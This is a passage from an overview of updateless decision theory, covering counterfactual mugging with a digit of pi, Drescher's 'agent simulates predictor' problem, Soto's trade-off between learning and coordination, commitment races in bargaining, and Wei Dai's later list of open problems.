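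Nesov suggested that the agent could calculate the digit before deciding, but that doesn't explain why it should refuse an offer available now. He also argued that nothing had gone wrong, because the larger prize is only available to the loser as a gift from the winner, and a winner that knows it has won has no reason to give anything away. He then withdrew this argument and wrote that Dai had convinced him he was confused and didn't know how to make decisions in problems like this. Dai replied that he was in a similar state.

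Nesov was bothered that learning the digit leaves an agent worse off whatever the digit is. An agent that expected 5 × 10¹⁹ units now gets 10¹⁰ if it has won and nothing if it has lost. He wondered whether the problem involves four agents, a winner and a loser in the actual world and another pair in the impossible one. All four could ignore the digit and who had won, and choose a strategy together. This would restore the larger prize, but two of the four would be agents the others can prove do not exist.

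Dai saw no obvious limit to how much an agent should ignore. If the paperclip agent should ignore the millionth digit of pi, perhaps it should also honour the bargain it would have made without knowing the first digit, or without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2. He also gave a practical example, in which two people with different goals are building an AI together and don't know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it could serve each of them. They can decide now how much weight each person's goals will get, though the weights will probably look wrong later, or they can let the AI work out a fair bargain once it knows more.

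### Writing the program in advance

In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a response to Dai, Vladimir Slepnev argued for ignoring the digit. In his argument, an AI has to write a program that will face the mugging with a digit of pi, and the AI will receive whatever the program wins or loses. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if the predictor asks. This is equivalent to deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any AI that gives the two possibilities similar probabilities should accept, so it should write a program that pays even after proving that the digit is even. To behave as it would want such a program to behave, the AI must keep using its original probabilities for mathematical statements forever.

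Nesov objected that the AI could calculate the digit and act on the result. Slepnev at first thought this defeated his argument, but changed his mind after another participant pointed out that the predictor asks for money only when the digit is even. "Pay if asked" and "pay if the digit is even" are therefore the same instruction, so the AI still has just one decision to make.

A simpler argument for paying is that about half of all digits are odd, so people who pay will come out ahead over many games. Nesov replied that this means coordinating with players whose predictors use other digits, which changes the problem. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* suggests a related way to avoid the mathematical question, which is to ask how the predictor picked the number. The first digits of enormous powers, for example, tend to follow Benford's law, under which small digits are more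 common and about 61% of first digits are odd. If the predictor uses such a digit and asks for money when it is odd, a payer can expect to gain 0.39 × 10,000 − 0.61 × 100, or roughly $3,840.

This turns the puzzle into ordinary uncertainty about the predictor's habits, and it is probably the right way to handle most cases one could meet. It also explains why nobody should pay a predictor that deliberately picks digits on which people lose. But Slepnev had a stricter case in mind, where the predictor's program always uses the millionth digit of pi, so only the mathematics is uncertain.

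### An agent that can work out the forecast

Newcomb's problem raises the same difficulty if the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. Drescher proposed this case, known as "agent simulates predictor", in April 2010. He distilled it from versions of the prisoner's dilemma that Dai and others had discussed.

The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can reason about what the agent will do. It expects the agent to simulate the predictor, learn the forecast and then treat the contents of box B as settled. Taking both boxes will then look $1,000 better to the agent, whatever the forecast. The predictor therefore forecasts "both boxes" and leaves box B empty. The agent runs the simulation, finds box B empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A weaker agent that can't run the simulation takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

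UDT doesn't prevent this, because its agents ignore only what they have observed. They still use the results of their own calculations, and the forecast here is one of those results.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes the problem exact by treating the agent and the predictor as programs that search for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent uses Soares and Fallenstein's search procedure, starting with the highest payoff, $1,001,000. The predictor fills box B only if it can prove that the agent takes one box.

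| Agent's search | Predictor's search | Agent takes | It receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger axioms, proofs of limited length | Weaker axioms, proofs of any length | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Weaker axioms, proofs of any length | Stronger axioms, proofs of limited length | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first row, the agent can't follow the predictor's whole search, but its axioms let it prove that it will take one box if and only if the predictor can prove that it will. So it proves that taking one box brings $1,000,000. In the second row, the agent has time to go through everything the predictor does. If box B is full, it proves that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000, and if box B is empty, it proves that taking both brings $1,000. It takes both boxes in either case, and the predictor can prove this in advance.

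A commenter noted that the agent in the second row is arguably right to take both boxes, because it doesn't know whether the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent can prove taking one box would bring it nothing, and can't prove it would bring a million.

Someone else objected that the predictor in Drescher's problem might as well be a rock, because its forecast doesn't depend on what the agent decides. Drescher agreed that it doesn't in UDT's sense of "depend", but answered that the problem calls that sense into question. His reply is fair. The predictor leaves box B empty because of how the agent reasons, and an agent that reasoned differently would find a million there.

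The obvious remedy is to decide on one box before running the simulation. A predictor that foresees this will fill box B. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* takes up Slepnev's number game, where an agent that can simulate its human opponent gets $1 while she gets $9. That agent would also do better if it could settle on a number first. Dai thought the right choice was clearer in Drescher's problem than in his own. But the formal versions of UDT gave an agent no way to decide to stop thinking, and an agent needs some basis for deciding which calculations to avoid.

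### When learning does harm

Free information, including a digit of pi, normally helps an agent that acts alone, because the agent can choose an act better suited to its circumstances. Suppose an agent may face either the mugging, with probability *m*, or a quiz that pays *X* dollars for knowing whether the digit is odd, with probability *k*, and that it will refuse to pay the predictor once it knows the digit is even. Learning the digit in advance raises its expected winnings from the quiz by *kX*/2 dollars, because it no longer has to guess, but lowers its expected winnings from the mugging by 4,950*m* dollars. If the two are equally likely, the agent should learn the digit only if the quiz pays more than $9,900.

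Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) treats this as a fundamental trade-off. An agent that learns a fact can act better in many situations, but it may lose the ability to coordinate with counterparts for whom the fact would have been different. The agent faces this choice for every fact it could learn. Soto and Abram Demski had tried to reconcile learning with coordination using a formal model of how an agent's mathematical beliefs improve as it thinks, but the model did not determine which facts an agent should take into account.

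Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision raises the same problem. If the decision depends on what the agent has learned, the agent will ignore the digit only when doing so benefits it, which it never does for a woman who knows she has lost. Otherwise, the agent has fixed its policy in advance.

Fixing a policy early is risky too, because the agent's beliefs at that moment may be badly wrong. In a comment under his post, Soto grants that someone who only wants to maximise expected value by her original beliefs should be updateless. But he expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complicated environments. Their mistaken beliefs may stay "trapped", since no later evidence can change the policy, and agents that started from different beliefs may fail to coordinate.

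Another suggestion is to keep only a small part of the agent ignorant. Two agents could each build the same simple subprogram, withhold the digit from it, and let the subprogram decide whether they pay. This makes coordination easier, because the subprograms can be alike even if the agents are very different. But the agent as a whole still has to choose to obey the subprogram. If it already knows it has lost, it has no more reason to obey than the mugged woman has to pay.

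### Committing before thinking

The trade-off is most dangerous when agents with different goals bargain with each other. Suppose Ruth and Tom play a game like chicken, in which each can insist on getting their own way or yield. If both yield, they get 3 each. If only one insists, that one gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they fight and each loses 10.

Ruth can avoid a fight by waiting to see what Tom does, but, as in chicken, he can exploit this by insisting. She could instead commit herself to insisting before she learns anything about him. Let *r* be the probability that Tom also commits himself without looking, and suppose that two people who both wait will both give way. Then

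Commit: 5(1 − *r*) − 10*r* = 5 − 15*r*

Wait: 3(1 − *r*) + *r* = 3 − 2*r*

Committing is better if *r* is below 2/13, or about 15%. If Ruth and Tom each start out thinking the other is unlikely to commit, they both commit and each lose 10.

More thought might save Ruth from this, but it could also lose her the advantage. Even without seeing Tom's move, she could become convinced that he will insist just by thinking through his incentives, and then she would give way. If he can foresee that, he will insist. So they are in a commitment race, where each wants to commit early, based on crude guesses, before learning something that would make backing down the better choice.

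Updateless agents are especially prone to such races because they want to choose a whole strategy before considering anything, including the other agent's strategy.

Soto argues against the idea that superintelligent AI systems will escape these conflicts simply by being updateless. Yudkowsky expects such systems to be intelligent enough to reach agreements that capture all the available gains. Soto accepts that they will probably solve many problems that look impossible to people, but points out that each would face others as sophisticated as itself, so bargaining would get harder as they improved. He thinks it less likely than not that most of them would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and avoid commitment races. He still thinks partial measures could help, since an agent may come to recognise kinds of information that are usually safe to learn.

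### Dai's second thoughts

In 2023 Dai, who had by then largely stopped working on decision theory, listed the problems he had hoped to solve or see others solve. One was the lack of a workable way to ignore mathematical facts. Another was how to define what would follow if a computation had a different output. The list also included commitment races, the mixed population in which causal agents do better than timeless ones, and the general difficulty of applying game theory to updateless agents.

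Other items concerned people rather than programs. UDT assumes that an agent gives no special weight to whichever copy it turns out to be, but people apparently do. An agent with such values will want different things before and after it learns which copy it is. UDT also replaces the probability of being a particular copy with how much one cares about each copy's situation, and Dai was unsure where those preferences should come from. Finally, UDT agents can inspect their own source code to work out whose choices are connected with theirs, but people can't, so it is unclear how they should apply the theory.

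Dai recalled that UDT had once looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once. He was now unsure whether it was on the right track. He thought philosophers might have taken more interest if its supporters had presented it as evidence that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised.

One researcher replied that the problems were less open than Dai supposed, citing a mathematical approach called infra-Bayesianism. Each agent begins by demanding the best result it could possibly get, then gradually lowers its demands until some group of agents can guarantee what its members want. Two agents that lower their demands at a similar pace reach a result that neither could improve on without making the other worse off. If their paces differ greatly, they may still both defect in a prisoner's dilemma. While working out the details, the researcher found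 that some of these claims were too strong. Dai said that in his experience, philosophical approaches that look close to success tend to run into new problems, and he still considered most of his list wide open.
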